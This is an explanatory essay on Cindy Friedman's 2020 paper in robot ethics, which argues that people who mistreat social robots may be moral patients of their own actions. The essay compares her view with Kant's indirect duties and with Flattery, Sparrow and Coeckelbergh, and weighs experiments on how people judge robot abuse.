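# Cindy Friedman's 2020 paper on how people's treatment of robots can morally harm the people themselves

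## What the paper argues

In *Human-Robot Moral Relations* (2020), the philosopher Cindy Friedman argues that people who treat a social robot immorally may morally harm themselves, and so be both the agents and the victims of their own actions. On her account, the robot only appears to be a victim. The paper belongs to robot ethics, the branch of applied philosophy that deals with how people should build, use and treat robots.

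Friedman wrote the paper in the philosophy department of the University of Pretoria in South Africa. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem supervised her master's dissertation there, *The Ethics of Artificially Intelligent Sexbots* (2020), and the Centre for AI Research, a network of South African university groups, funded it. In it, Friedman looks for ethical conditions on human interaction with sex robots. She argues that the conditions should concern how people use the robots rather than what they use them for, because technology is never good or bad apart from its use. The paper has the same human-centred outlook.

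Springer published Friedman's paper on 21 December 2020 in *Artificial Intelligence Research*, a volume that Aurona Gerber edited for the first Southern African Conference for Artificial Intelligence Research (SACAIR). The paper comes first in the book, on pages 3 to 20, according to the entry *1st SACAIR 2020* in the computer science bibliography dblp. The organisers had moved the conference to February 2021 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, so some catalogues call it SACAIR 2020 and others SACAIR 2021. At least three reviewers assessed each paper double-blind, and the organisers chose 19 of the 53 papers under review for the Springer volume, according to SACAIR's *Proceedings of the First Southern African Conference for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2020).

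### Agents, patients and robot minds

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for it. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong or morally harm, and that therefore counts morally for its own sake. "Patient" here has its old sense of one who undergoes something. Most adults are both agents and patients, but a newborn baby is only a patient, since nobody blames a baby for what it does.

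"Moral patient" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, a study of how people see robots, defines a moral patient by its status, as an entity that can or should be the object of moral concern, so that others must take account of its interests. But Banks also uses the term for a role in an event, the target of an action rather than the one who acts. Every human being already has the status, so Friedman's claim can be new only if it is about the role, meaning who is acted on when someone mistreats a robot.

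*Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots* (Friedman, 2022) borrows a definition of "social robot" from the researcher Maartje de Graaf. A social robot communicates in such a sociable way that its users can understand it in human social terms, relate to it and empathise with it. It does not have to look human. *Social Robots and Society*, by Nyholm, Friedman and Dale, gives the example of Paro, which looks like a baby seal and responds to people in a way that some find soothing. A humanoid robot is a social robot whose makers want it to look and behave like a human. Sophia, a well-known humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics, can simulate a range of human facial expressions.

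People respond to such machines as they do because of anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to things that are not human. In the 2022 paper, Friedman reports Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel's view that this tendency is an evolutionary adaptation that helped early humans tell friends from enemies and recognise predators. Designers of social robots now deliberately exploit it. Even people who know that they are talking to a machine, and that it is not conscious, can still respond to it as if it were human. When Friedman writes in 2020 of "perceived robot consciousness", she presumably means this kind of perception.

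Most discussion of how to treat robots has focused on whether robots themselves have moral status. Flattery sets out the usual reasoning in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*. On the "properties view", a being matters morally because of its own characteristics, and a leading candidate for the relevant one is sentience, the capacity for pleasure and pain. A sentient being therefore has moral status, which gives us a reason to protect it. Optimists and pessimists about robot minds can both accept this reasoning but disagree about whether any robot will ever be sentient. Flattery doesn't expect this disagreement to be settled soon, because the answer depends on the metaphysics of mind. A few philosophers, including David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, reject the properties view and hold a relational view, on which moral status depends on how beings relate and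 respond to one another.

Friedman wants to avoid debates about whether robots could be conscious, which she says often slow down discussion of human-robot interaction, while the ethical issues it raises are "actual and urgent". So she focuses on humans, rather than robots, as the moral patients.

### Humans on the receiving end

Friedman distinguishes three ways in which human interactants, her term for people who are interacting with a robot, may be moral patients.

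One person can do something to another through a robot. To take an invented example, a man programs his mother's care robot to mock her whenever she forgets a name. The robot delivers the insult, but the son is the moral agent and his mother is the moral patient, much as if he had insulted her in a letter.

Humans can also be moral patients to a robot's own actions. Suppose a lifting robot in a nursing home grips a resident too hard and breaks a rib. The resident has clearly suffered harm, but it is harder to say whether anyone has wronged them, because Friedman denies in her 2022 paper that present robots are full moral agents. She cites Peter Asaro, who holds that full moral agency requires consciousness, self-awareness and the capacity to evaluate one's own moral judgements, among other things. She also notes that this is disputed and that John Sullins defends robots as moral agents. If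 Asaro is right, the resident is a moral patient without a corresponding moral agent, unless the manufacturer or the nursing home is responsible. In that case the robot begins to look like a conduit again.

Finally, people who interact with robots may be moral patients of their own actions towards the robots. Friedman devotes the paper to this relation. For example, a teenager who torments a robot for fun would be both the agent and the patient if doing so affected the teenager.

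The philosopher John Danaher also warns that robots may reduce people to "moral patients", but he uses the phrase differently. As Friedman summarised his worry in 2022, people may lose the will to go out into the world and act as responsible agents once robots supply pleasures for which they would otherwise have to deal with other people. Someone content with a sex robot, for example, may stop looking for company. Danaher thinks civilisation is at stake, because the value system of liberal democracies depends on people who are able and willing to act responsibly. In his sense, people become patients by ceasing to act, whereas in Friedman's they become patients through how they act towards robots. A man who always treats his robot courteously but never leaves the house would fall under Danaher's worry but not Friedman's.

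### The argument step by step

Friedman compresses her central argument into one sentence of the abstract. Spelled out, with two unstated steps supplied, it runs:

1. People perceive social robots as conscious.
2. Treating a social robot immorally may morally harm the person who does it.
3. That person is the moral agent of the treatment.
4. Anyone whom an action morally harms is a moral patient of that action (unstated).
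5. So the person is both the moral agent and the actual moral patient of the same action.
6. Social robots are not in fact moral patients (unstated).
7. So the robot is no more than a perceived moral patient.

Friedman bases her conclusion on perceived consciousness and possible harm together. Presumably, they are linked because cruelty to something that seems to feel exercises the same dispositions as cruelty to something that does feel. Kicking a toaster mostly just exercises a bad temper, because a toaster doesn't seem to feel.

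Psychologists can test the claim that people perceive robots as conscious, along with related claims. For example, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, compared how viewers judge the same abuse of a robot and of a human. The claim about harm is partly empirical and partly moral. Experiments could in principle show whether people who beat robots grow more callous, but judging whether this harms them, rather than just changing them or harming other people, requires a view of what good character is and why it is good for the person who has it. To "morally harm" someone most naturally means to damage their character or capacity to act well. This reading fits the 2022 paper, where Friedman is concerned with the effect of robots on "our own moral character and moral development".

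Step 4 is conceptual, and a critic could dispute it. Smokers harm their own lungs, but few people would say that they wrong themselves. Damage to one's own character may be different, but that needs an argument. Kant did think that people have duties to themselves, and his remarks on cruelty to animals are the usual model for this kind of reasoning.

The phrase "immoral treatment" also risks making the argument circular. If the robot is not a moral patient, one could say that hitting it is immoral because it harms the hitter. But then the claim that immoral treatment harms the hitter is true by definition, and we still don't know which acts do the harm. A better reading is that "immoral treatment" means treatment that would be immoral if the robot were what it seems to be. Insults, blows and humiliation then count from the start, and whether they harm the person who inflicts them remains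 an open question.

The argument depends on what "may" means. If it means only that nobody has ruled the harm out, the premise is almost impossible to refute but supports very little, since nearly any habit may harm one's character. If it means that there is a real risk, the premise needs evidence, but even a modest risk would give people a reason to take care, just as driving drunk is reckless even if the driver gets home safely. Friedman also words her conclusion more strongly than her premise. She writes of the *possibility* of moral harm, and then says that human interactants *are* the actual moral patients of what they do, although possible harm shows only that they may be.

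It seems better to keep the "may" in the conclusion and say that people who mistreat social robots may thereby be the patients of their own mistreatment. This is weaker than Friedman's wording but still a substantial claim. Counting anyone who could suffer moral harm as a moral patient would also close the gap, but people would then equally be moral patients when they are kind to robots or nowhere near one, so the conclusion would add nothing new.

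She also probably does not entirely avoid the dispute about robot minds. In saying that robots are "no more than perceived moral patients", she takes a side in it, at least on the properties view. This does little damage to her argument, because steps 1 to 5 concern the human being and do not depend on whether the robot has an inner life. Only her claim about the robot's moral status depends on its having none. In the 2022 paper she considers only current robots, which she says cannot feel emotions, and the same restriction would make the 2020 claim easier to defend.

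Friedman calls the relation between humans and social robots "unique", which may be too strong. A video game character can also scream and plead without being conscious, and if tormenting a robot harms the tormentor, it is not obvious why tormenting the character would be harmless. A robot does have a body in the same room as the person, which de Graaf counts among the things that encourage people to treat robots as human, but this seems to be a difference of degree.

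### A man and his household robot

Consider a man who comes home every evening, insults his household robot and hits it. The robot has a face, and it flinches. (The case is an illustration and not Friedman's.)

He knows that the robot is a machine, but he still perceives its flinch as a flinch. That may be part of why he hits it, since hitting the sofa would not give the same satisfaction. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, which also notes how often people deliberately abuse robots, distinguishes two levels of description. At the level natural to someone dealing with the robot, it can be harmed, especially if it can display protest or distress. At a deeper level, current robots feel neither pain nor fear, so there is nobody to harm. When the man hits the robot in the evenings, he is responding to it at the first level, which is enough for perceived consciousness in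 Friedman's sense.

Treating a housekeeper the way he treats the robot would be cruel, so his treatment of the robot counts as immoral on the reading above. Whether it harms him is more doubtful. Over the months he may become readier to lash out, or slower to care when a face shows fear. If so, he is the actual moral patient of his own blows, even if he never notices, because moral harm need not hurt and part of the damage may be that he stops minding. But he may also keep the habit separate from the rest of his life, as a boxer does with a punchbag. In that case the harm premise is false of him, and his action has no moral patient.

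Friedman argues that a man who mistreats a robot can morally harm himself even if he lives alone and never harms another person. If he goes on to hit his wife, she is a further victim and a far more serious one. If the robot turned out to have been sentient all along, it would be a victim too, but he would still have harmed himself.

The kind of robot matters more. If the man kicks a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner and it just keeps cleaning, it is hard to say that he perceives a conscious being. In the abstract of the 2020 paper, Friedman writes about social robots in general, which include robot seals as well as humanoids. In 2022 she narrows her subject to humanoid robots, arguing that people anthropomorphise robots more readily the more humanlike they look and behave, although she grants that people form bonds with other robots too. By that reasoning, her earlier argument should be strongest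 for humanoids and gradually weaken as robots become less humanlike. The difference may be slight, though. *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* (2025) analysed 1,395 stories from 465 people and found that perceived moral patiency was largely the same for humanlike, animal-like and machine-like robots, so Friedman's argument would probably still apply if the man's robot were a seal.

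## Kant's indirect duties and Friedman's claim

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) argued that people should not be cruel to animals, even though they owe animals nothing. Robot ethicists have since applied his argument to robots, and it is the closest to Friedman's. Kant gave two reasons for his view, and her claim resembles one of them much more than the other.

### Kant's two reasons

For Kant, only rationally autonomous beings, which can govern their actions by reason, have moral status. He accepted that animals can suffer but did not think that this was enough, because of how he understood duty. *Kant's Treatment of Animals* quotes his description of a duty to someone as "moral necessitation by that subject's will". To owe someone a duty is to be bound by their will, and a dog has no rational will that could bind anyone. People therefore have duties only to themselves and to other people. A duty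 not to torment a dog can only be indirect, meaning that it concerns the dog but the person owes it to a human being.

In his *Lectures on Ethics*, Kant considers a man who shoots his dog because it is no longer useful to him. In the translation that Flattery quotes, the man breaks no duty to the dog, "for the dog cannot judge", but he damages the humanity in himself that he ought to show towards mankind. Someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". The man damages himself, but he owes the duty to other people, who may later suffer from his hardness. This reasoning is often called the brutalisation argument. The German bioethics centre DRZE illustrates it in *Brutalisation Argument* with William Hogarth's prints *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751), in which Tom Nero starts by tormenting animals and ends as a murderer.

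Kant gives his other reason in section 17 of his *Doctrine of Virtue* (1797). According to *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014), he says there that a man who treats animals cruelly fails in a duty to himself, because his cruelty dulls his sympathy with their pain and so weakens a natural tendency that helps him treat other people morally. Basaglia (2017), in *Compassione, doveri verso se stessi ed etica animale nella teoria kantiana*, concludes that Kant's duties regarding animals are first of all perfect duties to ourselves, which leave no latitude about when to fulfil them. Flattery, who works from the dog passage, classes the duty as imperfect, which leaves people some choice about how and when to observe it. If Basaglia is right, Kant's prohibition is much stricter than robot ethicists tend to assume.

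Even section 17 brings in other people, since it values sympathy partly for its use in dealing with them. But in *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard quotes a remark of Kant's that doesn't mention other people, in which he says that tormenting animals, or treating them without love, is "demeaning to ourselves". Kant also thought that people breach a duty to themselves when they wantonly destroy beautiful crystals or plants, because this weakens their disposition to love something without wanting to use it. A crystal can't suffer, so for Kant this kind of wrong does not require a sentient victim. However, the only lifeless things he discusses are natural ones, not artefacts.

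Arthur Schopenhauer thought that Kant's treatment of animals as mere things was an outrage to genuine morality. Many people would agree that torturing a dog is wrong at least partly because of what it does to the dog. Kant's argument suits robots better than animals in this respect, at least if robots feel nothing, because then there is no victim for it to leave out.

Kant's argument suits robots less well in another respect. He thought that cruelty deadens our sympathy with an animal's suffering, but a robot does not suffer. Anyone who applies section 17 to robots therefore has to claim that ignoring *apparent* suffering deadens the same sympathy. Friedman's premise about perceived consciousness can support this claim.

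### From the dog to the robot

Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, applied Kant's argument to social robots in a 2016 chapter on their legal protection. In the passage Flattery quotes, Darling says that "if we treat animals in inhumane ways, we become inhumane persons", and that this "logically extends" to robotic companions. The wording could fit either of Kant's reasons, because becoming an inhumane person is bad for the people one meets and may also be bad in itself.

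The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson had drawn a more definite lesson in 2011, arguing that ethical laws must require respect even for things without moral standing if there is "any chance" that people would otherwise treat each other worse. She added that Kant's argument becomes stronger the more a robot resembles a human being in appearance or functioning. But "any chance" is a very easy condition to meet. Swearing at a printer presumably has some chance of making people ruder to their colleagues, yet hardly anyone would want a rule against it.

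Flattery's version, the "Indirect Robots Argument", is more careful:

1. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become likelier to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that would make them likelier to treat humans badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

The first line is an empirical claim, and most of the argument's difficulties concern it. "Sentient-like" robots are those that look and behave like sentient beings, human or animal. To treat a robot "badly" is to treat it in ways that would be wrong if it had moral status, which is also the best reading of "immoral treatment" in Friedman's argument. "Regularly" means that a single kick doesn't count. According to Flattery, the damage happens because social robots engage dispositions we normally use with each other, such as empathy and reluctance to cause harm. Someone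 who keeps acting against these dispositions may weaken them, and so have less empathy for people and less reluctance to harm them.

Flattery assumes the second line, a moral claim, without arguing for it. It states a prima facie obligation, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. It seems hard to deny in that form, though how much the obligation requires depends on how much more likely the bad treatment becomes and how bad it would be.

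The conclusion is about how people should behave, but Flattery thinks it also gives a reason for laws or social norms that protect sentient-like robots. Such robots would then have rights in a loose sense, though those rights would exist to protect humans. *The Virtuous Servant Owner* describes people who reason like this as a "middle camp" in robot ethics. They hold that a mindless robot is neither a moral agent nor a moral patient, but that people still have moral reasons to treat it as more than a machine.

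Friedman seems to belong in this camp too, and Flattery lists her among the defenders of the indirect argument. But in Flattery's version, the argument ultimately protects other people whom the robot's abuser might mistreat, whereas in Friedman's abstract it protects the abuser.

### A castaway and his robot

To see whether this difference matters, imagine a man stranded for life on an island with a humanoid robot. He will never meet another human being. He beats the robot every day, and it cries out.

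It is hard to say from Flattery's argument alone what the castaway is doing wrong. He may be turning into someone who would treat people badly, but there is no one around for him to mistreat. In real life he couldn't be sure that no ship would ever come, which would give him some reason to stop. If we stipulate that none will, that reason disappears. The dog passage in Kant's lectures leads to the same result, because the duty it describes is to mankind.

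Section 17 is different, because the castaway still has duties to himself. These plausibly include a duty to stay fit for morality, whether or not he will get the chance to practise it on anyone. I think Kant's remark about demeaning ourselves supports this, since if tormenting something is demeaning, it is demeaning on an island as well. One could object that the sympathy he is destroying was valuable only for its use in dealing with others, but I think this reads Kant too narrowly.

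Friedman's claim also passes the test. If the beatings damage the castaway's character, he is their moral patient, whether or not they affect anyone else. On this point she is much closer to section 17 than to Flattery.

Mark Coeckelbergh, the relational theorist, falls somewhere in between. He treats social robots as "Kantian dogs", which we assume have no moral standing of their own, and gives four conditions under which people should still grant them indirect standing. One is that other people would regard someone who mistreats the robot as a bad person or a danger to humans. This makes virtue partly a matter of how others see us. The castaway has no one else to judge him, but he can still see how his character is changing, and Coeckelbergh also counts a person's own view of his character.

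Another of the conditions is that somebody has become attached to the robot. It would be wrong to hit a care robot that comforts a sick woman, for example, because of her feelings. Coeckelbergh describes this as respecting the human being as a moral patient, so he too moves the patient from the robot to a human. But she is not the person who does the hitting. On the island this condition could apply only if the castaway were fond of the robot he beats. (The remaining conditions cover robots that people need as partners in work or play, and robots whose moral standing is in serious doubt.)

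Robert Sparrow (2020) would find the castaway's cruelty troubling even if it had no effects. His *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* draws on virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that judges actions by the character they express. On this view, emotions and fantasies are themselves part of a vice. Only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot, so the castaway's pleasure already shows that he is cruel.

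Sparrow supports this with some invented cases. In one, a man owns a black robot butler and a white one. He is always polite to the white robot, but he swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Sparrow suspects that many people would call this racist and wrong, with little need to know whether the man goes on to mistreat black people.

Sparrow's motive is partly tactical. Arguments like Flattery's depend on whether behaviour towards representations of people carries over to real people, and the long dispute over violent media has split opinion into two camps that rarely persuade each other. Sparrow thinks some such influence is likely, and points out that roboticists rely on it when they build robots to teach children, who could presumably learn bad things from robots as well as good.

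### How much of this is new?

Friedman's claim is easy to confuse with Sparrow's, because both are about the person who mistreats the robot. Sparrow's objection to cruelty, carried over into the 2020 paper from earlier work, is that it can *reveal* a bad character, which it can do without damaging that character. Yet even Friedman (2025), in *Artefacts of Change*, summarises Sparrow as arguing that immoral treatment of robots would damage our moral character.

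If the castaway was already as cruel as a man can be before he was shipwrecked, beating the robot can't make him any worse, so on Friedman's account there may be no moral harm and no moral patient. Sparrow would still condemn him. A decent woman, by contrast, might have the job of scrapping old robots that plead with her as she dismantles them. She takes no pleasure in it, so she shows no cruelty, but after a year other people's pleas may no longer move her much. That would be bad for her, and Friedman's terms describe it better than Sparrow's do, assuming that scrapping pleading robots counts as mistreating them.

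The two also differ about kindness. Sparrow doesn't think being nice to a robot dog shows any virtue. He argues that a bungled murder attempt is almost as bad as murder, but a hopelessly bungled attempt to help someone earns far less credit than real help. Virtue also requires practical wisdom, which includes attending to the difference between a dog and an imitation of one. Yet Sparrow allows that people might become kind by practising on robots. Friedman asks what an action does to the person who performs it, and on that approach becoming kind would be a moral benefit, with no obvious reason to count only the harms.

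It is harder to distinguish Friedman from Kant. In a duty to oneself, the same person acts and is wronged by the action, so Kant already had the structure of her "unique" relation in 1797. Darling had already replaced the dog in Kant's argument with a robot. Focusing on the human rather than the robot was not new either. *Towards a social-relational approach* describes indirect arguments in general as centring on the moral status of the subject, the human who acts. A critic could say that Friedman has taken section 17, replaced the animal with a robot and restated "duty to oneself" in terms of moral patients.

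Kant also addresses a problem that the translation can hide. In discussing suicide in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he admits that it "seems absurd that a man can injure himself", since by an old legal maxim nobody wrongs a person who consents. He answers that people who use themselves as a mere means degrade the humanity in their own person, and that their consent doesn't make this all right. The castaway may be content to grow callous, so to say that he *wrongs* himself, and doesn't just change for the worse, we need either Kant's answer or a substitute for it. Many philosophers who like the brutalisation argument would not accept duties to oneself, so they would need a substitute.

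Still, Friedman's claim is more novel than the critic allows. When philosophers asked only whether the robot could be a moral patient, anyone who answered no had to see mistreating it as an act without a victim, and could worry only about its later effect on other people. Friedman points out that the person mistreating the robot may be a victim at the time of the act. This also distinguishes robots from animals for anyone who, unlike Kant, thinks that animals count for their own sake. If a man beats his dog, the dog is a victim and he may be one too, but if he beats an unfeeling robot and never hurts anyone else, he is the only possible victim.

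I think Friedman's claim is more a new description of a problem than a new argument about it. The reason for thinking that cruelty damages the cruel is Kant's, or very like his. But the description can change what people ought to do. Suppose a company sells a robot designed to beg for mercy while its owner hits it. On Flattery's argument, the company puts the public at risk, and it could answer by showing that its customers never hurt anybody. On Friedman's, this would not be enough, because the company might still be harming the customers.

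## Are robots only perceived victims, and are their abusers harmed?

Friedman's argument can fail in two ways. If robots are moral patients, the person who mistreats one is not the only victim. If mistreating robots doesn't harm the people who do it, there may be no victim at all. Whether robots are moral patients is mostly a philosophical question, but whether abusers are harmed depends on evidence, and there isn't much yet.

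### The relational reply

Calling a robot "no more than" a perceived moral patient contrasts how it seems with what it really is, and relational theorists reject this contrast. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, argues that the properties view requires more knowledge than anyone has, because nobody can directly observe a capacity to suffer and we have no "Book of Values" where we can look up which properties matter.

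He also thinks that the properties view makes ordinary behaviour look foolish. Elderly people who use Paro, the robot seal, stroke it and talk to it as they would to a pet or a baby. If Paro is really a machine, they are making a mistake. Coeckelbergh replies that an entity can appear to us in several ways, that none of them has priority in advance, and that "what matters, morally speaking, is how the entity appears". Seeing a robot as a "mere machine" is then one way of seeing it among others, and has to be justified as they do.

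It doesn't follow that robots are moral patients. Coeckelbergh declines to say that people should regard them as others, and leaves the answer to actual encounters between people and robots. But if he is right, Friedman can't settle the question in advance by using the word "perceived".

David Gunkel objects more directly to arguments of this kind. He called Darling's case for protecting robots for our own sake "thoroughly anthropocentric" and said it "instrumentalizes others". Friedman's argument seems even more open to this objection, because it focuses on harm to the abuser. Someone who has just watched a man beat a robot that begs him to stop may feel that Friedman has picked the wrong victim. Flattery replies that the objection ignores the indirect argument's assumptions. If only sentient beings count and robots are not sentient, there is no "other" to instrumentalise. This is a fair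 defence of the argument's consistency, but it gives Gunkel no reason to accept the assumptions.

Jecker (2023), in *Can we wrong a robot?*, asks whether some acts could wrong the robot itself. Friedman has to answer no. Jecker looks for a different answer in the value of relationships themselves, drawing on Eastern philosophy and on deep ecology, a school of environmental philosophy. This approach concerns robots in close relationships with people, so it suits a care robot whose owner loves it, but its implications are less clear for a household robot whose owner has only ever hit it. The robots that people treat worst will have the least protection unless even an abusive relationship gives a robot moral standing, and in that case we need to know what is valuable about such a relationship.

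Coeckelbergh faces a similar problem. A man may see his robot as a thing while his daughter sees it as a friend, and it is hard to say which appearance counts. Coeckelbergh allows that some ways of seeing are better than others, but thinks we can judge them only in particular situations. The properties view explains some past errors more simply. Slave owners who saw people as tools were wrong because those people could think and suffer, however they appeared to their owners. This seems a good reason to keep the distinction between actual and perceived patients.

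In *Is it time for robot rights?*, Müller finds the relational turn unmotivated but still takes people's reactions seriously. He suggests that our tendency to empathise with things that lack moral status gives them a "derived moral status". He adds that real AI systems typically contain no individual that could bear moral status. For example, if a household robot's software runs on a company's servers and also controls a thousand other robots, it isn't obvious whether the victim of a kick would be the body, the program or something else.

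*Robot Rights?* (2020) goes further and denies that robots are the kind of thing that could have rights. It also criticizes the debate for concentrating on first-world problems and giving less attention to biased systems, exploited workers and eroded privacy. Friedman's focus on humans answers only part of this criticism, because she is concerned with people who have a robot to mistreat, and they are rarely the least privileged.

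Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, defend a relational approach without claiming that any current AI is conscious. However, the harms they mainly cite are to people, such as the grief of users of the companion app Replika and the death of a fourteen-year-old whose family sued the chatbot company Character.ai. Friedman could accept that these relationships with machines matter and still hold that the machines are only perceived patients.

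### Staying neutral about robot minds

Friedman might avoid the question of robot consciousness by adopting the relational view, which doesn't require an answer to it, but she would then lose the contrast between actual and perceived patients. If she keeps the contrast by accepting the properties view, the phrase "no more than" commits her to an answer.

The simplest fix is to drop the phrase. Friedman could say that robots are perceived moral patients and may or may not be actual ones, and that people who mistreat them may be actual moral patients either way. She would lose only the claim that the robot is not a victim.

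Whether robots are only perceived victims sometimes matters. Suppose a prison lets violent men beat a humanoid robot, and this makes them gentler. An argument based on harm to the men then gives no reason to stop. But if the robot might be a real victim, the prison has to weigh possible harm to it against the benefit.

### Moral patients without rights

In *Sympathy for Dolores*, Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) seem to contradict Friedman by arguing that we should regard social robots as moral patients. (Dolores is a robot in the television series *Westworld*.) They still deny robots rights, on the grounds that existing robots are not sentient, that people make and use them as tools, and that nobody would put a robot's preservation before a human's rights.

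But Cappuccio and colleagues use "moral patient" in a weaker sense than Friedman does. They ask whether actions that affect or target a robot are ethically significant rather than neutral, not whether anyone can wrong the robot. On their account, mistreating a robot is bad for the user, and indulging one's bad inclinations on it is "a form of self-harm". Friedman could agree with nearly all of this. The main disagreement is over whether to call the robot or the user the patient. They published the point about self-harm almost two years before her paper appeared.

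They also use social recognition theory to explain how the harm might come about. The theory holds that people's sense of who they are depends on how others acknowledge them. A social robot appears to recognise its user, usually as its master. It obeys without question and may ignore rudeness that a human servant would resent. The user may come to enjoy this and expect the same from people. Driving a car gives someone more physical power, but the car doesn't appear to recognise the driver as its master.

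If this account is right, a woman who never hits her robot could still become more domineering by giving it orders all day and getting used to instant obedience. Friedman's phrase "immoral treatment" would then be too narrow, because ordinary use of an obedient robot might also harm its owner. But Cappuccio and colleagues concede that the empirical evidence for this theory of how character changes is sparse.

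### How people see the abuse of robots

The evidence is better on how people perceive robots and those who abuse them. Bartneck and Keijsers used a spoof film in which engineers taunt, kick and finally shoot a humanoid robot. An actor had played the robot before the film-makers replaced him with a computer-generated robot, so the experimenters could show the same acts with either a human or a robot as the victim. They cut each version into 16 clips, 14 of abuse and two of the victim fighting back. Excluding people who had seen the film or found it unrealistic left 127 of the 166 participants, of whom 59 saw the human and 68 saw the robot.

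Viewers rated the abuse on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required". The average rating was 2.40 for the human victim and 2.53 for the robot, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.275). When the victim fought back, however, viewers were more tolerant of the human (3.74) than of the robot (2.99). Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think robots deserve protection from harm but do not have the same right as humans to defend themselves.

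They also infer that viewers condemned the abuse because they saw the robot as humanlike, not because they condemn abuse as such. Otherwise, they reason, viewers would have judged the fighting back alike too. This inference seems hasty, because a viewer could think that bullying reflects badly on the bully whoever the victim is, and separately dislike the idea of robots attacking people. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that viewers judged the abuse alike. When the excluded participants were included, viewers rated abusing the robot as slightly more acceptable, though the difference was still not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.076).

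Abusing a robot can make it seem to have more of a mind. In the experiments reported in *The Harm-Made Mind*, people attributed more mind to a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state after observing someone harm it on purpose. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated the robot experiment with 429 people and then with 677, using preregistered hypotheses and analyses. Participants read about a Dr Richardson who either re-oils the circuits of a robot called George or stabs a scalpel into its sensors.

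Participants thought George more capable of feeling pain when Richardson stabbed it. They also judged Richardson less prosocial, meaning less inclined to help others. There was no evidence that the effect on perceived pain depended on whether George could detect and simulate emotions. Harming George indirectly increased how much of a mind people saw in it, by making the robot seem able to feel pain, but the direct effect of harm was to decrease how much they saw.

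This complicates Friedman's premise that people perceive social robots as conscious. The perception may shift during the abuse, and we don't know which way it shifts for the abuser. He has to override a stronger reaction to continue if each blow makes the robot seem more able to suffer, but continuing gets easier if each blow makes it seem more like a thing. People can also perceive a robot as conscious without believing that it is. In a pretest with 75 people, even the version of George that simulates emotions averaged only 3.25 out of 7 for the capacity to feel.

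In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, communication researcher Jaime Banks showed each participant a video of a humanlike robot, a spider-like robot with six legs, or a stationary machine with one eye. The study covered six moral areas, including care, fairness and liberty, and each participant came up with ways people might treat such a robot well or badly in three of them. Their answers ranged from damaging a robot's body to affirming its personhood and even worshipping it as a god.

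*Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* reports that the kind of robot made little difference to these stories, with two exceptions, both related to liberty. People who had seen the spider robot were the most likely to write about giving up resources to the robot, perhaps because they wanted to keep away from it. Those who had seen the humanlike robot were the most likely to write about making robots free by design.

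A robot's shape may still matter. All three robots spoke with the same recorded woman's voice, which may have made them seem more alike. The task also told people to imagine the robot on the receiving end. Flattery cites a 2009 experiment by Laurel Riek and others in which viewers who saw robots being mistreated empathised more with the humanlike ones. *Humanoid Robots Should Have More Rights than Robodogs* (2025) argues that humanoids need more protection than other robots because mistreating them could be dangerous for humans.

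None of these studies shows that abusing a robot harms the abuser, because the participants only watched, read about or imagined someone else's treatment of a robot. Readers' low opinion of Dr Richardson shows only how he seems to others, and he may have been just as callous before he abused the robot.

A direct test would involve randomly assigning people to mistreat a robot or treat it well, then comparing how they behave towards other people. Bartneck and Keijsers explain that this is difficult because ethics boards may refuse permission, people tend to behave well when they know they are being watched, and sophisticated robots are expensive to break. Participants who smash a cheap robot on instruction may be acting out of obedience rather than cruelty. A milder experiment, such as several weeks of rudeness to a voice assistant, should be easier to arrange. It would also suit Friedman's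 claim, since damage to character need not involve violence. Wieringa and colleagues described the evidence for a link between cruelty to robots and cruelty to living beings as scarce.

### Objections to the harm premise

Without direct evidence, philosophers have argued about whether the harm is plausible. Paula Sweeney thinks it isn't, because we believe that an animal is in pain when it cries out but explicitly believe that a robot isn't when it does the same. A man who smashes robots may therefore develop only a habit of smashing things he believes can't feel, which is no threat to people.

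Flattery answers that such beliefs have little effect on our moral reactions. In workshops that Kate Darling ran, groups spent about forty-five minutes with robot baby dinosaurs called Pleos and were then told to punish them and finally to destroy them. Everyone refused to destroy their Pleo, although nobody thought it could feel. Many people were similarly upset by a 2015 video in which a Boston Dynamics employee kicks the company's robot dog, Spot, and it scrambles to stay upright.

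The examples show that people can have these reactions even when they believe a robot feels nothing, but not that suppressing the reactions weakens them, as Flattery fears. Surgeons learn to cut into people without flinching, and we don't usually think this makes them indifferent to pain outside the operating theatre. Moreover, Darling's participants refused to damage the robots. People who readily abuse robots may have had weak reactions to begin with, and so less to lose.

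Sparrow's 2017 paper on sex robots raised a different difficulty, arguing that raping a robot can encourage the rape of women only if it represents the rape of a woman. More generally, abusing robots would encourage the abuse of people only when the abuser is, in some sense, representing the abuse of people. Flattery offers a dilemma. If we don't represent sentient beings when we deal with lifelike robots, the principle seems false, because we have moral reactions to the robots anyway. If we do represent sentient beings, automatically and unconsciously, then beating a lifelike robot always meets Sparrow's condition.

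The second half of this reply is stronger than the first. Sparrow's condition is about when abuse *carries over*. People react to robots without representing humans, but that doesn't show that abuse carries over in those cases. A man who beats a robot while picturing his ex-wife may be in much more danger of becoming cruel than one who beats it to see how it is built. If so, Friedman's premise would hold for some kinds of mistreatment but not for others that look the same from outside.

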